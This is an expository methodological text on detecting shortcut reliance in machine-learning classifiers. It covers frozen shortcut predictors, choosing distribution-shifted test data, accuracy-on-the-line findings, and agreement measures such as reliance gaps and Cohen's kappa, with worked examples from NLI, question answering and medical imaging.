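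A frozen predictor and a refitted one can give very different results. In Li's example with $\rho = -0.30$, the frozen predictor is right on 35% of items, while the refitted one learns to reverse the cue and is right on 65%. If $\rho$ were zero, both would score 50%.

| Frozen predictor | Refitted predictor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Above chance | Above chance | The cue still points the same way. |
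| Near or below chance | Above chance | The cue is informative, but its link to the label has changed. |
| Near chance | Near chance | The cue carries little information or hardly varies. |
| Above chance | Near chance | There are probably too few new items to refit the predictor. |

The link between a cue and the label can change without reversing. Suppose a length rule labels articles above 75 words as fake, and in the new data fake articles are about 300 words long and real ones about 150. The frozen rule labels everything fake, although longer articles are still more likely to be fake. Reporting AUC as well as accuracy would reveal this, because AUC depends on the ranking and not on the cut-off. Some predictors can't be applied to new sources at all. For example, a table of pneumonia rates by hospital has no entry for a hospital outside the source corpus.

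Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, argue for refitting when the aim is to audit a test set, because a predictor trained on separate data from the same source can miss that test set's quirks. They took questions about images and videos, trained a language model on the text of four-fifths of them, without the images or videos, and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the parts until every question had been tested. On VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos, this training raised the model's score from 24.7% to 42.7%. Before training, the model scored about as low on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5%) as on MMStar (24.2%), a test designed to require the images. Training added 13.6 points on those multiple-choice questions but only 5.4 on MMStar, a difference that the untrained model could not reveal.

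A refitted predictor reflects how the cue relates to the labels in the new data, but a frozen model was not trained on those labels. If the cue has reversed, a model that still follows it will give the same old answers as the frozen predictor. Measuring agreement with the model therefore requires the frozen predictor.

### How shortcut predictors go wrong

A predictor can pick up core features along with the shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues note that "animal" is a cue for entailment partly because a dog is an animal. UNMASK has the same problem with toxic comments. Its list of spurious patterns includes derogatory words such as "idiot", and removing them lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 66 points. But insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so relying on them is largely correct. A person has to decide whether a feature belongs to the task, because tests of association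 and of the model's behaviour can't determine this.

Knowledge from pretraining can also inflate a predictor's score. GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a knowledge-heavy test, without seeing the images. But when Brown and colleagues trained their smaller text-only model on the other questions in the test, its score hardly changed. They infer that GPT-4o relied mostly on prior knowledge rather than patterns in the test.

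Narrow predictors avoid much of this, but they miss shortcuts that are spread over many weak cues. In SNLI, even the most predictive words are rare, so a rule based on any one of them covers few items, but a classifier that uses all the words gets two-thirds right. The shortcut in the X-rays is also spread out. The metal markers that technicians place on patients help to identify the hospital, but in a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 out of 49 regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. Hiding the markers would have left most of the shortcut in place. It is worth building both a narrow predictor, whose score is easy to interpret, and a broad one, whose score suggests how much the narrow one misses.

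Researchers can build a predictor only for a shortcut they have thought of. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays without a single error. The researchers discovered only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the system stored one department's images with inverted colours. Automatic discovery helps only with shortcuts that the method can express. UNMASK, for example, cannot find a writing style or a topic that no one can express as a true-or-false line of code. A dataset may therefore still contain shortcuts even if every predictor tried so far scores low.

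### What a strong predictor leaves open

A high score shows that the data permit the shortcut, but not that a given model uses it. Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test items by whether their hypothesis-only classifier answered them correctly. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the shortcut. But a model that always gave the classifier's answer would have scored zero on the second group, and those items may also be harder for other reasons.

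In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested more directly whether NLI models ignore the premise. They chose SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, then edited the premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer, so it would mislabel every edited item whose original it had labelled correctly. RoBERTa labelled 76% to 90% of the edited items correctly for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment, so it did not always overcome the cue.

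The answer also depends on the dataset. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced one part of each input with the same part of another item chosen at random, which almost always makes the original answer wrong. Models trained on MultiNLI changed their answer only 47% to 82% of the time. On three reading-comprehension datasets, partial-input models beat always guessing the most common label by 32 to 71 points, yet full models changed their answer more than 95% of the time. Passing this test doesn't rule out every shortcut, though. A model that predicted entailment from word overlap would also pass, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis.

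## Choosing new data in which the shortcut's value has changed

A model's accuracy on new data can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut's own accuracy, $q$, has changed. Suppose a model gets a share $a$ of the aligned items right and a share $c$ of the conflict items. Its overall accuracy is

$$qa + (1-q)c.$$

If the new data differ from the source corpus only in how often the shortcut points to the right label, $a$ and $c$ stay the same, and the model's accuracy changes by

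$$\Delta q\,(a-c).$$

The difference $a-c$ is the model's reliance gap. It is at most 1, so the model's accuracy cannot fall by more than $q$ does. If the shortcut is right on 90% of the test items in the source corpus and 88% of the new items, even a model that always follows it loses only two percentage points of accuracy.

The first check is therefore to score the frozen shortcut predictor on the new data and compare that score with its score on the source corpus's test split. If the two scores are nearly equal, the model's accuracy on the new data cannot show whether it relies on the shortcut, however different the data look. If the new data contain enough conflict items, a researcher can still compare them with the aligned items.

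A small change in $q$ may be noise. With 500 items and $q$ near 90%, the standard error is about 1.3 points. $q$ can also change because the mix of labels has changed. If a length rule is right on 95% of fake articles and 75% of real ones, $q$ rises from 85% to 93% when the share of fake articles goes from half to nine-tenths, even though the rule's accuracy on each class has not changed. Scoring each class separately removes the effect of the label mix.

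The check needs correct labels for the new data. Some methods predict a model's accuracy without labels, for example from its confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they fail on datasets where a spurious attribute is strongly correlated with the category, which is the kind of data a study of shortcuts would use. The failure disappeared when the study grouped images by category alone, without a strong spurious correlation.

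### Five kinds of new data

Distance from the training data is a poor guide to whether $q$ has changed. *OoD Bench* (Ye, 2022) distinguishes diversity shift, in which the new data contain things that the training data lack, from correlation shift, in which a familiar feature such as colour has a different relationship with the label. Only correlation shift necessarily changes the value of a shortcut. The table lists five kinds of new data, ordered from nearest to the training data to farthest.

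| New data | What stays the same | What changes | What a researcher can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later data from the same source | Publisher or site, house style, labelling method | Events, names, vocabulary | Whether the cue still predicts the label over time; whether it causes errors only if the source has changed its habits |
| A new topic from the same source | Publisher or site, house style, labelling method | Subject matter | All three answers for cues tied to a topic; little about house style |
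| A held-out source | Task, usually the labelling method | The source's own quirks | All three answers for cues tied to a source, if every label occurs in the new data |
| An independently built corpus | The task, at least in name | Sources, collection, labelling, format, class prior | Whether the cue predicts the label elsewhere; errors may have several causes |
| A set with the cue reversed | Ideally everything except the cue | The cue's link to the label | Whether the model follows the cue and whether this causes errors, but not whether the cue predicts the label in ordinary data |

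Later data can expose cues tied to events, such as the name of a politician who has since left office. House style often stays the same, which is why Verma's later news articles barely lowered accuracy. Splitting by time can also give a harder test. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, trained a small language model to sort abstracts of scientific preprints into 172 categories, then tested it on abstracts from another period. Versions of the model that did better on the original period tended to do worse on the other. Something that helped the model in the original period was evidently misleading in the other, though accuracy alone does not identify it.

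Changing the topic but not the source tests cues that vary by topic. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, researchers can vary which religious, racial or other groups the comments concern. If a classifier treats a group's name as a sign of toxicity, its accuracy can change with the group. This test would reveal little about a cue that all comments on the site share.

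Holding out a source goes further because it removes cues that identify the training sources. With Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, researchers can train on three locations and test on a fourth with a different background. This works because many kinds of animal pass each camera. In a news collection where each outlet supplies only one label, all articles from a held-out fake-news outlet are fake, so a classifier that calls everything fake scores 100% on them. Holding out at least one outlet for each label avoids this problem. Developers of malicious-prompt detectors can similarly leave out one dataset at a time. Even then, the new source may share the shortcut, as a second news agency with Reuters's style would.

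An independently built corpus is the most realistic test and the hardest to interpret. When researchers train on four chest X-ray collections and test on a fifth from a different institution, the scanners, patients, annotation guidelines and frequency of disease all change together, so a fall in accuracy could come from any of them. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports such a fall. Simpler models lost as much accuracy on new data as complex ones, which makes it unlikely that model complexity caused the fall, but other explanations needed separate tests.

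A set with the cue reversed avoids most of this ambiguity. In Colored MNIST, the digits and their labels stay the same, but the association between colour and label is reversed. Waterbirds, a set of composite bird photographs, similarly reverses the association between birds and backgrounds. If a model's accuracy falls sharply on such data, the reversed cue is the most likely cause. But because the researcher chose the cue's value, the result does not show how often the cue would mislead the model in ordinary use.

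The reversal also has to be absent from the training data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tested models on several versions of *Colored MNIST*, including one with a colour correlation of −90%. Accuracy on that version was far below the typical accuracy on the others. Adding a version with a correlation of −80% brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical one, because models could then learn from data in which the correlation was negative.

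An independent corpus and a reversed set are useful together for testing a suspected cue. The frozen shortcut predictor's score on the independent corpus shows whether the cue still predicts the label there, and the reversed set cleanly measures whether the model follows the cue.

### Independent question-answering datasets often share the same shortcuts

Many studies test language models only on independent datasets and assume that a model that does well on them does not depend on shortcuts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested this assumption for extractive question answering, in which a model answers by copying a phrase from a passage. They compared ten models trained on SQuAD, a widely used dataset for this task, including some they trained themselves and some of the most-downloaded question-answering models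 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

They first ranked the models by how often their answers exactly matched the correct answers on five other datasets that earlier studies had used as out-of-distribution tests. They then ranked them by reliance on five shortcuts:

- choosing an answer that shares words with the question
- choosing an answer close to the question's words in the passage
- matching rare words between question and answer
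- choosing an answer of a certain length
- choosing the first entity of the right type, such as the first person named in the passage when the question begins with "Who"

The measure of reliance was the relative drop in accuracy from SQuAD validation items that a shortcut could solve to those it could not.

If a dataset exposes shortcuts, the models that rely on shortcuts least should do best on it. The researchers measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give a value of 1, and unrelated rankings give values around 0.

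The table shows the agreement for each dataset. The last column concerns a second experiment, in which the researchers trained a new model on each dataset and measured its reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts. They report two slightly different values of $\tau$ for TriviaQA and AdversarialQA.

| Dataset | Agreement with the ranking by average shortcut reliance ($\tau$) | Average relative drop in accuracy where shortcuts fail, for a model trained on this dataset |
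|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81–0.87 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76–0.78 | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD validation split (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22% |

Ten models make 45 pairs. A $\tau$ of 0.70 means that the two rankings order about 38 of them the same way, and a $\tau$ of 0.09 means that they do so for about 25, just over half. Someone choosing a model that avoids shortcuts would have done better using SQuAD's own validation split than using NaturalQuestions or SearchQA.

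With only ten models, these figures are uncertain. The $\tau$ between two unrelated rankings of ten models has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so SearchQA's $\tau$ of 0.25 could easily be chance. The differences among the top four datasets are too small to rank them. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that one well-chosen dataset can be a better guide than the average over many, but that average had a $\tau$ of 0.76, close to those of the best single datasets. The large gap between SQuAD's validation split and NaturalQuestions is better supported.

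A high $\tau$ also doesn't guarantee that the model with the best score on a dataset is the one that relies least on shortcuts. NewsQA agreed well with the ranking overall, yet the model that scored highest on it, a version of T5, had an average drop of 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for the least reliant model. A dataset can also be a reasonable test of shortcuts on average but miss the most important one. Answer length had the largest effect in nearly every case, lowering the models' accuracy by between 10% and 17%, but no dataset ranked the models well by their reliance on it, and the highest $\tau$ was 0.29.

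The second experiment suggests that new data may fail to expose a shortcut because relying on it could raise a model's score there too. Models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA depended on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD. Even models trained on AdversarialQA and NewsQA, which had the smallest average drops, relied significantly on three and four, respectively, of the seven shortcuts examined in this part of the study. The researchers conclude that the datasets share the same types of shortcut.

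This evidence is indirect, because the drop in accuracy also depends on how hard SQuAD's items are for a model trained on another dataset. Scoring a frozen predictor for each shortcut on each dataset would be more direct. Shared shortcuts also can't explain all the results in the table, since TriviaQA was the best test even though training on it gave one of the most reliant models. The researchers suspect that unusual formats spoil some tests. SearchQA's passages contain separators between sections, and NaturalQuestions has references within its passages, so scores on them may depend mostly on how well a model handles the format.

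### Accuracy on the line

In-distribution accuracy predicted out-of-distribution accuracy fairly well in this study, and *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) had found a similar pattern on a larger scale, mostly with images. It compared models on shifted versions of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as well as on satellite images and other tasks. Models that were more accurate in-distribution were usually more accurate out-of-distribution too. The relationship is close to a straight line on the probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so researchers call it "accuracy on the line".

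Across many datasets, models with the highest accuracy on the source corpus also did better on the new data. Many took this as evidence that shortcuts rarely matter in practice. If models gained source accuracy by learning cues that mislead them elsewhere, the most accurate ones should have done worse on the new data. Teney and colleagues quote a large study by Wenzel and colleagues that looked for a trade-off between the two accuracies and found none.

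*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that ordinary training, if done carefully, matched the best methods designed for new domains. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) similarly found that, on tabular data, predictors that used all features were more accurate in both their original domain and new ones than predictors restricted to features that cause the outcome.

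These results are good evidence that using every available cue often improves performance on the datasets researchers have tested. They don't show that models avoid shortcuts, because models that rely on a cue also do well on new data where the cue still predicts the label.

### When a shift can reveal reliance on a shortcut

Salaudeen and colleagues make this objection in their audit of out-of-distribution datasets. They call a dataset misspecified for testing shortcuts if its shift doesn't make the shortcut harmful. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the audit, gives the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the patients had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, but a test set in which most patients have tubes would not show this.

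The audit derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on a shortcut. Salaudeen and colleagues (2024) had earlier stated, in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, that the shortcut's correlation with the label must either reverse in the new data or have a sufficiently lower signal-to-noise ratio, meaning that the shortcut carries much less information relative to its random variation.

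A small calculation shows how much reduction is enough. Let the label be +1 or −1, and let the core cue equal the label plus random noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The shortcut equals $b$ times the label plus independent noise of the same size, with $b = 1$ in training. A classifier adds the core cue and $t$ times the shortcut, and answers with the sign of the total. Its accuracy is

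$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+tb}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $t = 0$ the classifier ignores the shortcut, and with $t = 1$ it gives both cues equal weight, which is the most accurate choice in training.

| Classifier | Training data ($b = 1$) | Shortcut weaker ($b = 0.7$) | Shortcut much weaker ($b = 0.2$) | Shortcut reversed ($b = -1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
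| Ignores the shortcut ($t = 0$) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Gives it half weight ($t = 0.5$) | 91.0% | 88.6% | 83.7% | 67.3% |
| Gives it equal weight ($t = 1$) | 92.1% | 88.5% | 80.2% | 50.0% |
| Shortcut predictor | 84.1% | 75.8% | 57.9% | 15.9% |

At $b = 0.7$, the shortcut predictor's accuracy has fallen by more than eight points, yet both classifiers that use the shortcut still beat the one that ignores it. Comparing only the three classifiers' scores would reveal little sign of a problem. At $b = 0.2$, the order reverses, and the classifier with the highest training accuracy has the lowest accuracy on the new data. The equal-weight classifier falls behind the one without the shortcut when $b$ drops below $\sqrt{2}-1$, or about 0.41. At that point, the shortcut predictor is still right on 66% of items, well above chance.

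A shortcut can therefore weaken and still be worth using, even for classifiers that combine two cues, as most trained models do. Li makes the same point about a classifier that always gives the shortcut's answer.

Salaudeen and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold, so they doubt that most of the datasets they audited can expose a shortcut. They recommend preferring datasets without accuracy on the line and looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change a spurious correlation.

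The absence of a line doesn't prove that a dataset is a good test, though. The scores that Štefánik and colleagues report give a $\tau$ of only about 0.13 between accuracy on SQuAD and accuracy on NaturalQuestions. There is hardly any line, yet accuracy on NaturalQuestions still doesn't identify the models that rely least on shortcuts. A strange format or noisy labels can also scramble the ranking of models. The recommendation is better used to rule out datasets, and the frozen shortcut predictor to choose among those that remain.

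### Subsets in which better models do worse

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, by Salaudeen and colleagues, uses OODSelect to find the subsets in which better models do worse. This method does not require anyone to name a shortcut in advance.

They first train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same source corpus and measure each model's accuracy on a held-out part of it. They then record in a matrix $Z$ whether each model classified each shifted item correctly (1) or not (0). A vector $s$ marks which items belong to the subset. For a chosen subset size $S$, OODSelect looks for

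$$\min_{s}\ \operatorname{corr}\!\left(\text{acc}_{\text{source}},\ \frac{Zs}{S}\right) \quad\text{with exactly } S \text{ items selected.}$$

The second term in the correlation is each model's accuracy on the subset. The researchers convert both accuracies to the probit scale before computing the correlation. They cannot try every subset, so they let each entry of $s$ vary between 0 and 1, penalize departures from the chosen size, and optimize the selection with gradient descent.

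They count a correlation below −0.3 as a reversal. The largest subsets that reached this threshold varied widely in size.

| Shifted data | Models | Items | Largest subset with a reversal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new institution | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments, different identity groups | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour images from a new hospital (5) | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
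| Everyday photographs from another collection (VLCS) | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour images from a new hospital (4) | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs from a new location | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches, after training on other styles (PACS) | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation between source accuracy and accuracy on the new data was 0.85 in the full set of chest X-rays but −0.83 in the selected subset of 50,000. The negative correlation weakened as the subset grew, and was close to zero at 60,000.

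The obvious objection is that anyone who can choose the items can manufacture such a pattern. Suppose that, out of 100 items, model B gets 25 right that model A gets wrong, A gets five right that B gets wrong, and the two do equally well on the other 70. B is better overall, but if someone removes the 25 items that only B gets right, A is better on the remaining 75. A subset like this exists whenever the weaker model gets anything right that the stronger one misses.

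A subset's size in the table can be much larger than the number of items that give one model its advantage. Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in Jarvis's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. This is true of the subsets as a whole, but in the example, A's advantage on 75 items comes from only five of them. Most patients in the chest X-ray subset may likewise get the same result from a better model as from a worse one.

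The researchers' main defence was to test the selection on models that had played no part in it. They chose the items using 60% of the models, compared versions of the selection using another 20%, and computed the reported correlations on the last 20%. The pattern remained, though it should have disappeared if it had come from the accidental errors of particular models. Since related models can make the same accidental errors, the researchers also repeated the analysis with different architecture families for selecting the items and testing the selection. In the chest X-rays, the example they show, the reversal became weaker but did not disappear.

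They also tried simpler ways of picking items:

- Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation in most cases, so taking a smaller sample does not cause a reversal.
- The items that most models got wrong usually gave a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the pattern. There were exceptions. For the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays the correlation was −0.44, compared with −0.98 for OODSelect's subset of that size.
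- The images farthest from the training data, as measured by the image model CLIP, often gave a positive correlation, which supports the earlier point that distance is a poor guide.

To check whether a few unusual models produced the reversals, the researchers used rank correlation, which outliers affect less. They report that their conclusions did not change. Their figures support this for chest X-rays but not in every case. In subsets of 500 to 2,500 tumour images from hospital 5, the ordinary correlation was between −0.61 and −0.87, while the rank correlation was positive, between 0.26 and 0.36. A few outlying models probably account for the reversal in those subsets.

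The final models are new, but the researchers score them on the same images or comments that the method picked out, so none of this tests the selection on new items. The result shows that better models systematically fail on these items, but not why. Wrong labels could be the reason, because a better model gives the true answer more often and so scores lower on mislabelled items, even if it was held out from the selection. The control with the hardest items does not rule this out, because it covers only items that nearly every model gets wrong.

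Another result counts against wrong labels as the main cause. The researchers tested vision-language models, which classify images from descriptions of the categories, without training them on the source corpora. The better models scored higher on the selected items, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. If most of those items had wrong labels, the better vision-language models should also have scored lower. The evidence is modest because, as the researchers point out, these models may have seen the public datasets during training.

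A stronger test would be to describe the subset in terms that apply to new data, then collect more items of that kind. This is partly possible for the chest X-rays, which come with clinical records. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, and on those with an enlarged central chest cavity. But the records only partly describe the selection, since a category of pleural conditions made up 68% of the selected images, compared with 61% of the full set. A researcher who already suspects a shortcut can more simply check whether its conflict items are more common in the subset than outside it.

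### Reversals without selecting items

Teney and colleagues had already found reversals in complete test sets, which answers part of the objection about selection. They used Camelyon17, the dataset that supplied the tumour images, and started from ten networks trained by the dataset's creators. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten random seeds and one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers built on the same network, those with higher accuracy on the source hospitals usually had lower accuracy on the new hospital.

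The differences in source accuracy were small, so the researchers also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on similar features, which gave a much wider range. In several networks, accuracy on the new hospital first rose with source accuracy and then fell. The two-cue calculation gives the same rise and fall. At $b = 0.2$, accuracy on the new data rises until the shortcut's weight reaches 0.2 and then falls, while accuracy on the source corpus keeps rising until the weight reaches 1.

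Salaudeen and colleagues nevertheless found a correlation of 0.99 across 944 models on all the images from one of the held-out Camelyon17 hospitals. The two findings are compatible because they come from different sets of models. When a set ranges from weak architectures to strong ones, the large differences in general ability can hide a smaller trade-off between versions of one network. For example, when Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the reversal vanished. They found reversals on four of the five other datasets they tried, including the preprint abstracts and Waterbirds.

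This affects how researchers should pick the model they test. They usually keep the version from the training epoch with the highest accuracy on the source corpus's validation split. If there is a trade-off, this tends to discard the versions that do best on the new data, and researchers who test only the version they kept cannot detect this. Saving versions from several epochs of each training run takes little extra effort and lets researchers see whether accuracy on conflict items was falling while validation accuracy was still rising.

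## Tracking agreement between the shortcut predictor and the model across splits

Once the new data are chosen, the researcher compares the model's answers with the shortcut predictor's answers on every split, in four steps:

1. Freeze both predictors, including any cut-off in the shortcut rule.
2. Run both on the training, validation and test splits of the source corpus and on each shifted corpus.
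3. In each split, use the correct labels to sort the items into aligned and conflict items.
4. Compute the same quantities in every split.

Freezing the model matters because a little more training can change its behaviour greatly. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid textures over photographs of ten kinds of object. They first trained two networks on images whose texture matched the object only at chance rates. When tested on conflict images, these networks chose the object indicated by the texture 6.8% of the time. After one more epoch of training, on images where the texture was a strong cue, they did so 82.7% of the time.

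The test split is the right baseline for the source corpus because a model may have memorised the conflict items in its training split, as the classifier of Puli and colleagues did. On the training split, such a model would seem not to follow the shortcut at all.

Any items that lack the cue belong in a third group. *SpurLens* (2025), which looks for spurious cues in models that process both images and text, compares accuracy on images with and without a cue. All the models it tested recognised objects less accurately when the cue was absent. This comparison measures how strongly the cue's presence is associated with higher accuracy, while conflict items show whether the cue misleads the model.

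### Why raw agreement is misleading

The follow rate is the share of items on which the model gives the answer the shortcut points to. Let $a$ be the follow rate on aligned items and $c$ the follow rate on conflict items. (So $c$ is not the accuracy on conflict items here.) Since a share $q$ of the items are aligned, the model and the shortcut predictor agree on a share

$$\text{raw agreement} = qa + (1-q)c.$$

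Even if the model behaves the same way in the new data, so that $a$ and $c$ stay fixed, raw agreement changes by $\Delta q\,(a-c)$. A researcher who tracked only raw agreement could mistake a change in the data for a change in the model's behavior.

With two labels, a model that doesn't give the shortcut's wrong answer on a conflict item must give the right one. Its accuracy on conflict items is therefore $1-c$, and its accuracy on aligned items is $a$. The reliance gap is the difference:

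$$a - (1-c) = a + c - 1.$$

If the model's errors are unrelated to the cue, it is equally accurate on both kinds of item and the gap is 0. If it always gives the shortcut's answer, $a$, $c$ and the gap are all 1.

This constructed example has two equally common labels. Model A partly follows the shortcut, with $a = 0.98$ and $c = 0.42$ in both splits. Model B ignores it and is right on 94% of items of either kind. The shortcut's accuracy falls from 90% in the source corpus to 60% in the shifted one.

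| | Model A, source | Model A, shifted | Model B, source | Model B, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut accuracy ($q$) | 90% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Raw agreement | 92.4% | 75.6% | 85.2% | 58.8% |
| Model's accuracy | 94% | 82% | 94% | 94% |
| Reliance gap | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Kappa on correctness | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Kappa on predicted labels | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.18 |

Both models have the same accuracy on the source corpus. Model A follows the cue exactly as before, so the 17-point fall in its raw agreement with the shortcut is not evidence that it relies on the shortcut less. Model B never used the cue, yet its agreement falls further, by 26 points, because it keeps giving the right answer as the shortcut becomes less accurate.

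The reliance gap can also mislead. If a length rule and the model both call every article fake, as they nearly did on Haroon's second collection of Urdu news, the fake articles are the aligned items and the real ones are the conflict items. The model then gets every aligned item right and every conflict item wrong, so the gap is 1 even if the model ignores length.

Computing the gap separately for each correct label solves the problem. Among fake articles, the researcher compares the model's accuracy on those the rule calls fake with its accuracy on those the rule calls real. If the rule calls none of them real, the gap is undefined, as it should be, because the data can't show whether the model responds to length. The four groups formed by the two labels and the rule's two answers also give the worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group. *Inference Dynamics* (2026),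 a study of image classifiers, reports worst-group accuracy alongside accuracy on aligned items, to check that a method that improves accuracy on conflict items doesn't lower it on aligned ones.

The basic figures to report for each split are $q$, $a$, $c$ and the numbers of aligned and conflict items, preferably broken down by label. Readers can calculate raw agreement, accuracy and the reliance gap from these, but they can't recover $a$ and $c$ from raw agreement alone.

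### Two ways to correct for chance

Two predictors can agree often without having anything in common beyond being accurate. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that independent predictors would reach:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers can compute it either on the predicted labels or on whether each prediction is correct. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call the second version error consistency and use it to compare the mistakes of people and image classifiers. In one comparison, the kappa for errors was 0.33 between people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image network.

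With two labels, the observed agreement is the same in both versions, since two predictors give the same answer exactly when both are right or both are wrong. Only the chance term differs. For predicted labels, it depends on how often each predictor uses each label. In the constructed example both use each label half the time, so $p_e$ is 50%, and for model A on the source corpus

$$\kappa_{\text{labels}} = \frac{0.924 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} \approx 0.85.$$

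For correctness, the chance term depends on how accurate the predictors are. The shortcut is right on 90% of the source items and model A on 94%, so independent errors would give an agreement of $0.90 \times 0.94 + 0.10 \times 0.06 = 85.2\%$, and

$$\kappa_{\text{correctness}} = \frac{0.924 - 0.852}{1 - 0.852} \approx 0.49.$$

Kappa on predicted labels therefore includes agreement that arises because both predictors are good at the task, which is why model B scores 0.70 on the source corpus without using the cue. Kappa on correctness removes the agreement due to shared accuracy, so it is better for detecting reliance. Kappa on predicted labels is useful for checking whether two predictors agree only because both call nearly everything fake. In that case, it stays near zero even when raw agreement is close to 100%.

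Kappa on correctness still depends on $q$, so it drops from 0.49 to 0.44 even though the model hasn't changed. At $q = 0.99$, the same follow rates would give 0.24. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains this dependence with a model in which one classifier copies another's response with some probability and otherwise responds independently. The paper proves that kappa equals the copying probability multiplied by a factor that depends on how often each classifier is right. The factor is 1 if the copied classifier is right exactly half the time.

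If a model copied the shortcut's answer on a randomly chosen share $p$ of items and ignored the shortcut on the rest, its reliance gap would be exactly $p$, whatever the value of $q$. Model A behaves as if it copied the shortcut on 40% of items and answered about 97% of the rest correctly. A real model may instead give the cue a little weight on every item, and the gap can't distinguish these two cases. Kappa on correctness equals the gap when a sample has equal numbers of aligned and conflict items, so a researcher can balance the items before comparing kappa across splits.

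Kappa on correctness is most useful for comparing several possible explanations of a model's errors. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people on questions about images under four viewing conditions to find which group's errors most resembled each model's. The measure was the number of disagreements divided by the number expected from accuracy alone, a ratio that approximates $1-\kappa$. Given their accuracies, a model called SigLIP and people who only glimpsed the image were expected to disagree on about 430 questions. They disagreed on about 370, fewer than SigLIP did with any other group. A researcher could make the same comparison using a length rule, a topic classifier and a house-style classifier in place of the groups of people.

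A close match does not prove that the model uses the best-matching cue. Geirhos and his co-authors call similar errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for a similar strategy, and note that two different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. Here, the model may instead follow another cue that occurs together with the best-matching one.

### How many conflict items are enough

A shortcut that works well on the source corpus leaves few conflict items there, so $c$ is hardest to measure in the split that serves as the baseline. If both splits in the constructed example contain 1,000 items, the source split has 100 conflict items and the shifted split has 400. The 95% margin of error for $c = 0.42$ is

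$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{n}},$$

or about ±10 points with 100 items and ±5 points with 400. The margin for $a$ is only about one point in either split. The change in the reliance gap between the splits therefore has a margin of about ±11 points, and a gap that really fell from 0.40 to 0.32 could easily go unnoticed.

When $q$ is high, enlarging the whole test split is an inefficient way to get more conflict items. Getting 400 of them at $q = 0.90$ takes a test split of 4,000. A fifth of the articles in the Reuters collection would contain only about 36 conflict items for the agency's name, which gives a margin of about ±16 points if the model follows the cue on half of them. Oversampling conflict items helps, and it doesn't affect $a$ or $c$ as long as the researcher draws them at random from all available conflict items.

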